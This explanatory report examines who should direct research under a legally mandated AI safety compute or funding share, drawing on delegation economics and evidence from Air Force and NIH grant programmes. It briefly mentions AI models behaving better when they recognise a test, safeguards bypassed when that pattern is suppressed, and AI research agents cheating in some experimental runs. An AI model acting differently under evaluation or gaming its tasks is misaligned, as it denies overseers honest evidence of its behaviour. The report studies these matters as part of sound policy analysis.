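# Who directs the research under a mandated AI safety share

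## What is a mandated safety share, and what does directing it involve?

A mandated AI safety share is a legal rule that makes AI developers devote at least a set fraction of their research money or computing power to safety research. Safety research is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm, such as testing what a model can do, studying how it arrives at its answers, or training it to keep to what people intended. The rule would apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Its advocates argue that competition pushes companies to put staff and hardware into their next product, and that a company that moved resources to safety on its own would fall behind. A law that binds every competitor removes most of that disadvantage. Some proposals from 2026 add a second purpose, which is to slow the whole field down. A large enough share would do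 this because computing power used for safety cannot also be used to make models stronger.

A mandated safety share sets the amount of research but not its content, so someone still has to choose the projects. That could be the developer, a regulator, a panel of scientists, or an outside funder. These candidates have different knowledge and goals.

The share can take the form of money or of compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. Money pays salaries and can go to a university as easily as to a company's own staff. Compute means time on specialised chips, which a research budget cannot always buy. Anthropic, a leading developer, has stated in a company filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Outsiders can count compute more easily than research spending, but it is harder to establish what the chips are being used for. Gan (2026) notes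 in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that cloud providers can see whether a job trains a model or serves customers, but that telling safety research from capability research (work that makes models more able) is harder.

A percentage also needs a base, such as all of a developer's compute or only its research compute. Gan, an economist, models a developer that starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The split is a modelling assumption rather than a measurement. Under it, safety research gets 5% of all compute but about 9% of research compute. A rule that reserved a third of research compute for safety would take about 18% of the total.

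### The proposals and their size

The best-known figure dates from October 2023, when a group of prominent researchers called on companies and governments to give at least a third of their AI research and development funding to safety and ethical use. The call came a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain. Insurance Journal counted three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and a Nobel laureate among the signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kahneman. The proposed share was measured in money, and "ethical use" covers much that a narrower definition of safety would leave out.

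The most detailed proposal for compute is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It suggests that frontier developers use at least 25% of all their compute for safety research and at least 70% to serve outside customers, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Safety would get at least five-sixths of the compute that doesn't serve customers, so this is a far heavier demand than the call for a third, even though 25% is the smaller figure. Developers could run the research themselves or donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. Auditors with wide access inside the companies would check the allocation, and the results would be public by default.

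The group recommends starting with a floor of about 5% rather than 25%, and raising it once the arrangement produces more safety progress than capability progress. At 5%, the public would lose little even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. The group also wants government and companies to run a pilot at between 5% and 20%, mostly to work out the details. It spent most of a week on the whole plan and calls it tentative.

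Others tie the share to what models can do. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a November post on LessWrong, ptd (2026) asks for a quarter of compute to go to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmark results, and for more after that. According to the post, the strongest public model at the time of a recent large AI-assisted theft scored 169. The post also says that safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost, and ptd chose the midpoint of that range. The AI Futures Project offers its own 25% as an example. Neither figure is based on an estimate of how much safety research there is to do.

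### OpenAI's pledge of 2023

In mid-2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, voluntarily pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. The compute would go, over four years, to a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

Both men resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) then reported, citing half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the company had never provided the 20%. OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although its total use never came near the promised level. In April 2026 Tech Brew reported a *New Yorker* finding that the team had received only around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Fortune did not name its sources, so the exact shortfall depends on insiders' accounts. Leike made the general complaint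 publicly when he left, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The wording of the pledge would have made it hard to enforce in any case. One person told Fortune, as Quartz recounted, that OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year for four years, a fourfold difference. The pledge also covered only compute "secured to date", which fixed the amount at a fifth of the company's 2023 holdings even as those holdings grew. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes in his scenario, a fifth of the initial stock would be 1.25% of the stock two years later.

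There was a further weakness that a better-drafted percentage would not have fixed. The team had a percentage, but the company's leadership decided on each request for chips, and that power mattered more than the percentage.

### No mandate so far

As of 7 December 2026, no American law or leading bill is known to contain a minimum safety share. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, which *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In early December, there were three serious bills in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their evaluation regimes and powers to block dangerous models. The strongest of the three, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal body set bounds on "inputs to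 the development of frontier models". A regulator might use that power to cap the compute used for capability research, which would free chips but not require anyone to use them for safety.

California has come nearest to mandating a safety share. State senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta have proposed a bill that would make leading developers publish monthly figures for the compute they use for safety and for advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. The bill would also cap the share of compute used for AI systems that build their own successors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) mentions no minimum share for safety, but a state that collected the monthly figures would have the measurements needed for one.

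A mandated share is also not high on the list of what campaigners ask for. Governor Gavin Newsom's November recommendations for California concern independent testing, emergency shutdown and limits on self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In September a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with its minimum demands, which were binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and protection for stronger state laws.

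The answer is less certain outside the United States. Gan's November 2026 survey of earlier commitments includes OpenAI's pledge and the researchers' call for a one-third share, but no statute from any country.

### Five decisions

Arguments about the size of the share tend to assume that the research is valuable. In one scenario in Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe starts at 75% and falls to 51% when extra safety compute is taken from customers' allocation and used early. The model treats safety research as a single use of compute and doesn't distinguish good projects from bad ones. A real share would include both, and someone would have to tell them apart.

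Direction is the power to decide what counts as safety research, which questions have priority, which projects run, who carries them out, and what the researchers publish or stop. A hypothetical project shows how different parties can make these five decisions.

Suppose staff at an AI developer suspect that their newest model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. Some researchers propose a study in interpretability, the branch of safety research that examines a model's internal computations. They would record the model's internal activity on ten thousand test prompts and ten thousand ordinary ones, search for a pattern that separates the two, suppress that pattern, and see whether the model behaves worse in tests. They ask for six people for eight months and two million chip-hours.

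Someone must first decide whether the work counts as safety research, and here a regulator does so by writing the definition. The answer isn't obvious, because the same recordings might reveal computation that the model could do without, and engineers could use that to make it faster and cheaper. A safety project's capability spillover is the part of its result that also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities. Its forecast for its own plan assumes that the 25% for safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly, on top of the 5% the plan leaves for capability research. Definitions can also be very wide. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal for a voluntary alternative to a mandate, would give companies a 25% tax credit on safety spending above the previous year's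 level, and its eight qualifying areas include data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration. The Treasury and the tax authority would decide what is eligible. If a mandate used that list, a company could fill its quota with privacy work without studying the internal workings of any model.

The study meets the regulator's definition, as do several hundred other possible projects. A scientific panel then ranks research questions. It places "does the model behave differently when it is being tested?" near the top, above, say, how to make models refuse dangerous requests more reliably. It reserves a tenth of the year's safety compute for the testing question. The panel does not review individual proposals.

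Three teams apply under that heading, each with its own method, and an outside grantmaker reads the applications. The grantmaker picks the interpretability study, grants it 1.2 million of the two million chip-hours, and turns down another team's plan to question the model in conversation.

The developer decides who does the work. The study needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training, and the developer will not let them leave its own machines. It assigns four of its own researchers and admits two from a university as guests. If it had assigned two trainees and a cluster of ageing chips instead, the study would have achieved little, even with the same definition, priority and grant.

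Six months later, the team finds the pattern. It also finds that suppressing the pattern makes the model's safeguards easier to bypass with prompts, so a full paper would show readers how to bypass them. An independent auditor decides that the team may publish its method and main result but must withhold the code that locates the pattern. The auditor could also have halted the project, for instance if most of the benefit was going to the company's next product.

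Five bodies have now directed one project, and any of them could have caused it to fail. In practice, one body usually makes several of the decisions, and people name an arrangement after whoever picks the projects.

### Four arrangements and two pairs of terms

There are four main options for who directs the research. The developer may choose its own projects, with the law setting only the amount. A regulator may choose, as a public agency does when it draws up a research programme and makes companies pay for it. An independent scientific panel of outside experts may rank or select projects. Or an external grantmaker, an organisation separate from both the developer and the regulator, may receive the money or compute and have its own staff make the awards.

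Whoever chooses the research can do so in two ways. In directed research, the funder specifies the question or product in advance. It might ask, for example, for a test that shows whether a model detects that it is being evaluated, to be delivered by June. In investigator-initiated research, scientists or firms propose questions and the funder picks among the proposals. Both are possible under any of the four arrangements, since a regulator can invite open proposals and a developer can give its researchers a fixed assignment. Direction is also a matter of degree. The invented panel, for example, named a question and left the method to the applicants.

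Any comparison of the arrangements involves two considerations, competence and capture. Competence is the ability to tell in advance which projects are likely to produce useful safety results. It depends on technical skill and on access, because some of what a chooser needs to know about a frontier model exists only inside the company that trained it. Capture occurs when a choice meant to serve the public is bent towards the interests of a company, a profession, a donor or a political office. It can happen without bad faith. A developer's research managers may honestly prefer the projects that help the next release, and a panel of interpretability researchers may honestly find interpretability the most promising field.

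## When is it better to let the best-informed party choose?

The best-informed party, the developer, also has the most to gain from a biased choice. Economists study this conflict as a problem of delegation, in which a principal, who starts with the right to decide, leaves the decision to an agent, who knows more but has different aims. Under a mandated safety share, the principal is the regulator, acting for the public, and the agent is usually the developer.

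*Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) traces the theory to Bengt Holmström's 1978 work. Holmström showed that a principal should give an agent more freedom when their preferences are closer. Three later models clarify what the principal gains and loses by doing so.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A regulator with a legal right to approve every safety project has formal authority over all of them. If it receives 200 proposals and has the staff to examine only 20, it will probably approve most of the others unread, and the developer has real authority over those.

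In their model, neither the regulator nor the developer knows at first what the possible projects are worth, but each can investigate. The regulator learns the value of every project with probability q, and the developer does so with probability d. A side that doesn't learn every value learns nothing. The regulator's favourite project is worth 1 to the regulator. The developer's favourite is worth c to the regulator on average, where c is between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two sides' interests agree.

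Suppose the regulator keeps the right to choose. When it is informed, it picks its own favourite and gets 1. When it is uninformed but the developer is informed, it accepts the developer's proposal, since c is better than nothing. Leaving out the cost of investigating, the regulator can expect:

q + (1 − q)dc

Now suppose the law gives the choice to the developer. An informed developer picks its own favourite, and an uninformed one follows the regulator's advice. The regulator can expect:

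dc + (1 − d)q

If q and d stay the same, the regulator gains qd(1 − c) by keeping the right to choose. Formal authority therefore matters only when both sides know what the projects are worth and disagree about which to pick, so a regulator that never learns anything about the projects gains nothing from it.

But q and d depend on who has the right to choose, because that right affects how hard each side investigates. When the regulator can overrule the developer, the developer's findings count only if the regulator is uninformed, so the developer's reward for learning is proportional to 1 − q. When the developer has the choice, its reward is proportional to 1 − kq, where k is the fraction of its maximum benefit that it would get from the regulator's favourite project. Since k is normally below 1, giving the developer the choice gives it more reason to investigate and the regulator less.

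This can reverse the answer. In an invented example, q is 0.3 and d is 0.6 when the regulator keeps the right to choose, and q is 0.1 and d is 0.8 when it delegates that right to the developer. If c is 0.5, the regulator expects 0.51 by keeping the choice and 0.42 by delegating it. If c is 0.8, it expects 0.64 by keeping the choice and 0.66 by delegating it.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that principals tend to delegate a decision when it matters little to them, when it matters a lot to the agent, when they can trust the agent with it, or when it is too new for them to have built up expertise. AI safety research is new, which favours letting the developer choose, but it also matters a great deal to the public, which favours the regulator.

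Two further results give a regulator that lacks staff or time reason to let the developer choose. First, the principal investigates only briefly before approving when a decision is urgent, as it would be for a regulator reviewing work on a model that its developer will soon replace. Second, an agent that expects the principal to overrule it will not help the principal investigate unless their interests are close enough. A regulator that used a developer's internal test results to reject the developer's proposals might then receive fewer test results.

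### A list of permitted projects

A regulator can also set limits and let the developer choose within them. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010), a principal announces a permitted set of projects from which an agent may choose. The principal can verify the chosen project's characteristics but does not know which other projects were available to the agent. A mandate with a legal definition of eligible research would work similarly. The regulator could check that a project qualified but would not know about a better one that the developer chose not to mention.

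Each project has a benefit u for the developer and a value v for the regulator. Armstrong and Vickers prove that the regulator does best by permitting exactly those projects for which v is at least r(u), a minimum that depends on u. They also show that a minimum of zero, which would permit every project that does some good, is too lenient whenever the developer sometimes has more than one project available.

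Suppose the regulator starts with a minimum of zero and raises it slightly for projects that are lucrative to the developer. This rules out some projects that were barely worth having, so the regulator loses almost nothing. Sometimes the developer has another permitted project and does that instead. On average the substitute is worth clearly more than zero, so the regulator gains. The gain is larger for more lucrative projects because they would otherwise have displaced more alternatives, so the minimum should rise with u.

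A version of the paper from two years earlier, Armstrong and Vickers (2008), has a case with a simple formula. The developer's benefit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the regulator's value anywhere between −1 and 1. The developer has m projects on average, and the regulator gives no weight to the developer's profit. The best rule is then:

r(u) = mu / (4 + mu)

If the developer has four projects to choose from on average, a project worth nothing to the developer only has to be harmless. A project worth 0.5 to the developer must be worth at least 0.33 to the regulator, and a project worth the maximum of 1 must be worth at least 0.5. With twelve projects on average, the minimum for a project worth 1 to the developer rises to 0.75. A large developer with hundreds of research ideas should therefore face a much stricter list of permitted projects than a small one with two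 or three.

The list can be looser where projects that benefit one side tend to benefit the other. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, may serve both safety and sales. Armstrong and Vickers find that when the agent must make an effort to find projects, the principal may also need to permit some that are bad for the principal, because otherwise the agent stops looking.

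The rule also depends on the regulator keeping its word. Sometimes the developer will truthfully report that it has nothing on the list, and the regulator must then refuse a project that would have done some good. This would be awkward under a mandated share, because the money or chips would sit idle despite a decent proposal. But if the developer expected the regulator to approve such projects anyway, it would have no reason to offer anything better.

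*Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) describes the canonical model of project selection as one in which the agent can propose only one project and the principal can only accept or reject it. Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, relax both restrictions. Their principal doesn't know what projects to expect, so it tries to limit its worst-case regret, which is the gap between the value of the best available project and the value it can expect to get. It should approve any project above a high bar and approve those below the bar with a probability that falls as the agent's benefit rises. It does better still if the agent may submit two projects, the agent's favourite and the principal's. A regulator could copy this by requiring each developer to submit a second proposal, chosen for its safety value alone.

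### Leaving the choice to scientists

In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) ask when scientists should choose their own work and when a manager should direct them. They model a multi-stage line of research that produces something of value V only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which completes the stage with probability p, or an alternative that may be more interesting but does not advance the line.

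Scientists prefer the practical strategy in a fraction s of cases. A university lets them do what they prefer and pays a basic wage R. A firm makes them follow the practical strategy every time. Scientists value their freedom, so the firm has to pay R + (1 − s)z, where z is the extra pay that makes up for having to do the less appealing work. With one scientist and one stage left, the expected results are:

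- firm: pV − R − (1 − s)z
- university: spV − R

The firm does better when (1 − s)pV > (1 − s)z, which simplifies to pV > z. At an earlier stage, the value of reaching the next stage replaces V, and it is lower than V because the remaining stages cost money and may fail. The expected gain from giving scientists orders early in a line of research may therefore be too small to cover the extra pay, so universities should do the early stages and firms the late ones.

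A firm could try to get the same benefit by promising its scientists freedom. Once they have joined, though, the manager gains by directing them, and the scientists know this when they negotiate their pay. Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google have let some employees spend one day a week on their own research, but a company can withdraw such a privilege. University administrators don't share in profits and have little reason to interfere, so scientists can believe a university's promise of freedom. In this model, academia is essentially a way of committing to leave the choice with scientists.

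The paper gives an example of a research line with eight stages, in which each scientist on the practical strategy has a 10% chance of completing a stage. The best plan keeps the first three stages in a university, which gives the line a 7.8% chance of reaching the end. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because at the higher wage the firm hires very few people for the early work. The example assumes that academic labour is free, which exaggerates the difference. The paper cites Stern (2004), who estimated from job offers to new biology PhDs that freedom of this kind is worth roughly 20% to 30% of salary.

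A second advantage of academia depends less on wages. Scientists who leave the practical path sometimes start a new line of research. A firm that judges the new line too far from any payoff will keep everyone on the old one.

Applied to AI safety, the model suggests leaving researchers free on questions whose use is distant, such as what it would mean for an AI system to have a goal. It suggests directing them on work close to use, such as a test that a developer needs before its next release. These conclusions are weakened because a firm in the model directs its scientists towards whatever pays, and a safety result may not pay the firm anything. Direction by a developer therefore brings the advantage of focus only if a regulator or someone else gives the developer a reason to pursue safety.

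The other difficulty is the price of compute. In the model, a university can afford a stage that is too early for a firm only if sz is greater than R. If each scientist also needs compute costing K, whoever the employer is, sz must be greater than R + K. A saving on salaries can easily meet this condition for theoretical work or experiments on small models, but is unlikely to for a study that needs two million chip-hours on a frontier model.

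### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to compare the parties that could choose the research. A developer can always carry out project B, which has a safety value of 4 and benefits the developer by 6. Half the time, it can also carry out project A, which has a safety value of 10 and benefits the developer by 2. The developer has enough compute for only one project.

If the developer chooses freely, it takes B every time, and the safety value is 4. If the law instead permits only projects with a safety value of 5 or more, the developer does A when it can and otherwise does nothing, so the expected value is half of 10, or 5. The rule gives a higher expected value even though the developer does nothing half the time.

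A regulator that chooses for itself finds the best available project with probability q. The best project is worth 10 half the time and 4 the other half, or 7 on average. When the regulator fails, it funds something worth 1. Its expected result is 7q + (1 − q), or 1 + 6q. This is better than letting the developer choose freely if q is above 1/2, and better than the rule if q is above 2/3.

A scientific panel might be more competent, with q = 0.8, which gives 5.8 by the same formula. But suppose the panel funds work from its members' own field a quarter of the time, and that this work is worth 3. The expected value then falls to 5.1 (three-quarters of 5.8 plus a quarter of 3). The panel is still slightly better than the rule, and would stay better until it favoured its own field about 29% of the time. The one-quarter figure is hypothetical, but researchers have measured how real reviewers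 treat work close to their own.

| Who chooses | Expected safety value |
|---|---|
| Developer, freely | 4.0 |
| Developer, among projects worth 5 or more | 5.0 |
| Regulator with q = 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Regulator with q = 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Panel with q = 0.8 that favours its own field a quarter of the time | 5.1 |
| Someone who always finds the best project | 7.0 |

The ranking depends on the numbers. If project A existed only 30% of the time, the rule would yield 3 and free choice would still yield 4. A threshold outperforms free choice only if the developer has something better to offer often enough, which in this example means that A exists more than 40% of the time.

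The regulator's score also depends on what it does when it doesn't know the answer. Aghion and Tirole's regulator then accepts the developer's proposal. Here it would fund B, worth 4, instead of something worth 1, for a score of 4 + 3q. A regulator like this never does worse than free choice, and it beats the rule once q is above 1/3. But it has to recognise its own ignorance, be willing to approve what the developer wants, and avoid discouraging the developer from looking for projects.

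Guo and Shmaya's random approval would improve the rule. Suppose the regulator always approves A and approves B 30% of the time. A developer that has both projects gets 2 from proposing A and an expected 1.8 from proposing B, so it proposes A. When it has only B, the project still goes ahead 30% of the time. The expected safety value rises from 5 to 5.6. But a public agency would probably struggle to defend a lottery over safety projects, and Armstrong and Vickers set random rules aside partly because they doubted that anyone could commit to one.

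### Can anyone verify a project's safety value?

The rule in the example works because the regulator can tell a project worth 4 from one worth 10. If the developer can pass B off as worth 5 or more, it will do B every time, and the value falls back to 4. Partial checking can be worse than none. Suppose the regulator detects half of all inflated claims and funds nothing when it detects one. The developer expects 3 from an inflated claim for B and 2 from an honest proposal of A, so it always exaggerates. Half the time it is caught and no research takes place, so the expected safety value is 2, compared with 4 without checking.

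The general theory supports the same conclusion. A regulator that can verify the chosen project can use a simple threshold to secure at least half of what it would get if it saw every project. Hajiaghayi and Shin credit this 2018 result to Jon and Robert Kleinberg. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) shows that if the developer can lie without limit and the projects look alike beforehand, the regulator does no better than if it picked a project at random. It also shows that thresholds become useful again if the developer can hide evidence of a project's value but cannot invent it. A regulator would therefore want evidence that a developer could withhold but could not fake, such as results from a test that someone else designed and ran.

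Checking also costs money. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who pays for each project it inspects and an agent who may misreport. If asking the agent is free, the principal can always secure at least a third of the best attainable result with the better of two simple policies. One is to ask the agent for a single proposal and inspect it, and the other is to choose without the agent's help. When inspection is very expensive, choosing without the agent can be better, and a regulator would then do best to fund the kind of project with the highest average value.

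In AI safety, money alone may not buy a reliable check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that nobody can directly measure whether an advanced AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as people intend, because researchers cannot put it in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the proxies reveal. Bowkis and colleagues worry that this judgement may be wrong in ways that no reviewer notices. They are writing about research by AI agents, but they apply the point about measurement to human research as well. Among the tasks that are hard to supervise, they list dividing resources between research directions, which a mandate would have to assign to somebody.

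The proxies can also reward the wrong work. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on common safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability across dozens of models, and found that many of the safety scores correlated closely with capability. A developer could raise its score on such a benchmark just by making its model more capable. If the regulator based its threshold on that score, ordinary product research would qualify for the safety share.

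Some safety problems can be measured much better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Each method had to improve several benchmarks at once without significantly lowering the model's general ability. The researchers then tested it on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For all ten failures, the model trained with the agents' top-scoring method did better on that hidden benchmark than the untrained model. Methods the agents had tuned to a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests. The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

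A regulator could turn this procedure into a threshold rule by requiring improvement on several tests, including a secret one, and no gain in general capability. The last condition would be new, as Chen and colleagues checked only for losses. The rule would cover only failures that people can already measure. The study leaves out harder problems, such as how to supervise a system on tasks that people can't judge, or how to uncover information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. If a mandated share paid only for verifiable work, developers would spend it on the measurable problems, and research on the others would need other funding.

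The value of q is just as uncertain. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asked human experts which of two AI research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. The experts were right 48.9% of the time, and an AI system 64.4%. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a small model reached 77.1% on a similar task after training on past results. Because q also depends on how many projects there are and how much they differ, these percentages are not estimates of it, but they cast doubt on the assumption that experts, whether at a developer or on a panel, can spot the better project in advance. A regulator could buy such a forecasting system as easily as a developer could, which would narrow the gap in competence between them. But these systems learned from ideas that already had benchmark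 scores, and nobody has a comparable record of which safety projects made later models safer.

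## Does directed research do better or worse than investigator-initiated research?

Economists have traced what research projects led to in fields outside AI, including a few cases where the same funder ran directed and investigator-initiated programmes at the same time. The results seem to conflict. The US Air Force got more out of firms that proposed their own ideas than out of firms that answered a specification. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, got at least as many publications from targeted calls as from open ones. Differences in what the studies compared explain much of the conflict.

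### Two competitions at the Air Force

The Air Force gives research grants to small firms through the federal Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. Its competitions used to be very specific. One asked for an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the service might need, while continuing to run the specific ones. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, measured how winning each type of competition affected firms.

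The study uses a regression discontinuity, which looks for a jump in later success at the line between winning and losing. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because stronger firms win more often and would have done better anyway. Evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force added up the scores, ranked the proposals within each competition, and funded them from the top until the money ran out. Firms just above and just below the line had similar scores, and only the size of the budget put the line between them, so if success jumps there, the award is the likely cause.

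The method fails if evaluators can manipulate scores to lift a favoured firm above the cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no unusual cluster of firms just above the cutoff, and no difference between firms on either side in 11 characteristics measured before the award. Scores on the three criteria also varied a lot. For 81% of applicants, at least one of the three scores overlapped with scores on the other side of the cutoff, so a single evaluator could not easily have controlled the outcome.

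The main sample consists of 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The study followed them until January 2023.

| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a specified award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | +11.4 percentage points | no significant effect (estimate −8.6) |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | none |
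| Any patent | +8.9 points | negative, weakly significant |
| Highly original patent | +7 points | none |
| Further SBIR awards | none | positive, weakly significant |

The contract figure matters most, because the armed forces can use a technology from the programme only if they sign a further contract for it. An increase of 11.4 percentage points is large when only about 17% of the sample won such a contract, but the estimate is imprecise, and Howell and colleagues advise caution about its exact size. Open winners also had less money and time. They received about $50,000 for three months, while winners of specified competitions received about $150,000 for nine.

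In the last row, winning a specified award raised a firm's chance of winning more of them by an amount roughly three times the average rate. This fits an old complaint about "SBIR mills", firms that live on successive grants and never sell a product, but it is the least certain result in the table.

### Did the open call work, or did it attract better firms?

Before they applied, 9.7% of applicants to open competitions had venture funding, compared with 2.3% of applicants to specified competitions, and more of the open applicants were based in places like Silicon Valley. If the open awards worked only because startups make better use of a grant, the lesson would be to recruit startups, and the wording of the call wouldn't matter.

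Howell and colleagues' results barely changed when they controlled for each firm's age, size and narrow field of technology. When they split the sample by age, the effects on military contracts and original patents appeared among the older firms.

They also compared topics within the specified programme. They used software to measure how much the proposals within each topic differed from one another, taking more variety as a sign of a looser topic. Winning in a looser topic led to more and better patents than winning in a tight one. There was weaker evidence that it also led to more military contracts, and no clear effect on venture investment.

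The third test used 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition before they applied to an open one. For these firms, with all controls included, an open award raised the chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points and of a highly original patent by 10.7 percentage points. The effect on venture investment was no longer significant, so that part of the main result may well depend on who applied. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, hidden differences between applicants could account for up to about half of the gap between the programmes in contracts and venture investment.

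The Small Business Technology Council, an association of small technology firms, criticised an earlier draft of the study, which estimated effects of 7.5 points for contracts and 5.4 for venture investment. It objected that many open winners already had investors and would have raised more money even without the grant. This would be a serious problem for a simple comparison, but it matters less here because near-miss firms had investors too. The 2024 version also controls for earlier venture funding, with similar results.

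SBTC also pointed out that firms in the specified competitions won other military contracts more than twice as often (32.4% against 14.8% in the draft's figures). Howell and colleagues reply that these firms won those contracts at higher rates whether or not they got the award, so the award did not cause the difference.

SBTC makes a stronger case when it asks what the programme is for. It wants to judge the programme by Phase III contracts, in which the military or a large contractor pays to take an SBIR technology further. Air Force Phase III contracts fell from $541 million in the first three quarters of the 2020 fiscal year to $359 million in the same part of 2021. That total combines both kinds of competition, so it is weak evidence about either. SBTC also argues that awards made from 2017 to 2019 had not had time to mature, which would apply to its own figure too. But it also argues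 that some military technology has no commercial market and will not exist unless the Air Force pays for it, and that such work should get more than a fifth of the budget. The study doesn't settle that, since two of its measures, patents and venture investment, favour technology with a market.

Congress was persuaded by the open model and since 2022 has required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR programme to hold at least one open competition a year. The Air Force has aimed to spend 80% of its SBIR budget on open topics and 20% on specified ones.

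Research on specified topics can also succeed. The Department of Energy names the topics for its SBIR grants too, and Howell's earlier study of those grants found strong positive effects. The department's topics are looser than the Air Force's, and about half of its 2019 awards went to firms that had not won in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Defense Department. The Air Force's results may have been poor partly because it kept funding the same firms.

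### The price of moving a scientist

Most NIH money goes to investigator-initiated projects, but the agency also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for a named subject. Staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they use these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science in which the agency has no active grants. Members of Congress also ask for research on particular diseases, often after patient groups lobby them, and those diseases tend to appear in later calls. NIH staff then broaden the requests. When Congress asked for work on Zika after the 2016 outbreak, for example, the resulting call covered many bacteria and viruses.

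Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on. He compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications to measure how similar they were. He then modelled the chance that the scientist would apply, in the form:

chance of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × money on offer + δ × expected number of rivals

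The equation has to include the number of rivals because a large pot of money attracts competitors, which deters some scientists. Without it, money would look less effective than it is. The ratio of σ to φ then measures how scientists trade off money against familiarity.

The data cover about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and about 1 in 1,800 led to an application. In one of the estimates Myers published to check the main result, a call that was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) closer to a scientist's past work raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000. One standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the most similar 1% had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of similarity.

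In *The Economics of Science* (2024), a set of lecture slides, Myers puts the elasticity of research direction to expected funding at about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding shifts a scientist's direction by about 1%. He calculates that scientists would accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work, which is not a dramatic move, in return for about four times the expected grant funding. In his illustration, a scientist who has run a trial of a Zika vaccine in monkeys might next run a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys or develop a new method of tracking genetic changes in viruses.

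The NIH pays far less than four times as much for directed research, so it may not be as poor value as these numbers suggest. Awards under targeted calls were about 8% larger than open awards in the same research area and year, and 12% to 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. Most scientists don't apply for such a small increase, and the calls mainly attract people whose work is already close to the topic.

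The targeted grants were also productive. Myers compared 4,949 applications to targeted calls with 29,488 open applications, using a technique meant to correct for stronger applicants being more likely to win. Targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open ones, and he found no reliable difference in the standing of the journals. He concludes that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, and that this may more than make up for the extra cost. Scientists who won targeted grants made lasting changes to the direction of their research.

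A funder could not have identified these more productive scientists in advance by counting their publications. Before they applied, the two groups had published almost the same number of papers as first or last author, about 17 each. Afterwards, applicants to targeted calls published 10.3 on average and the others 9.0. Myers limits his conclusion to the scale on which the NIH used targeted calls at the time. If an agency put half its budget into targeted calls, it would run out of scientists whose work was already close to the subject and would have to pay others to switch subjects.

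### Freedom after the award

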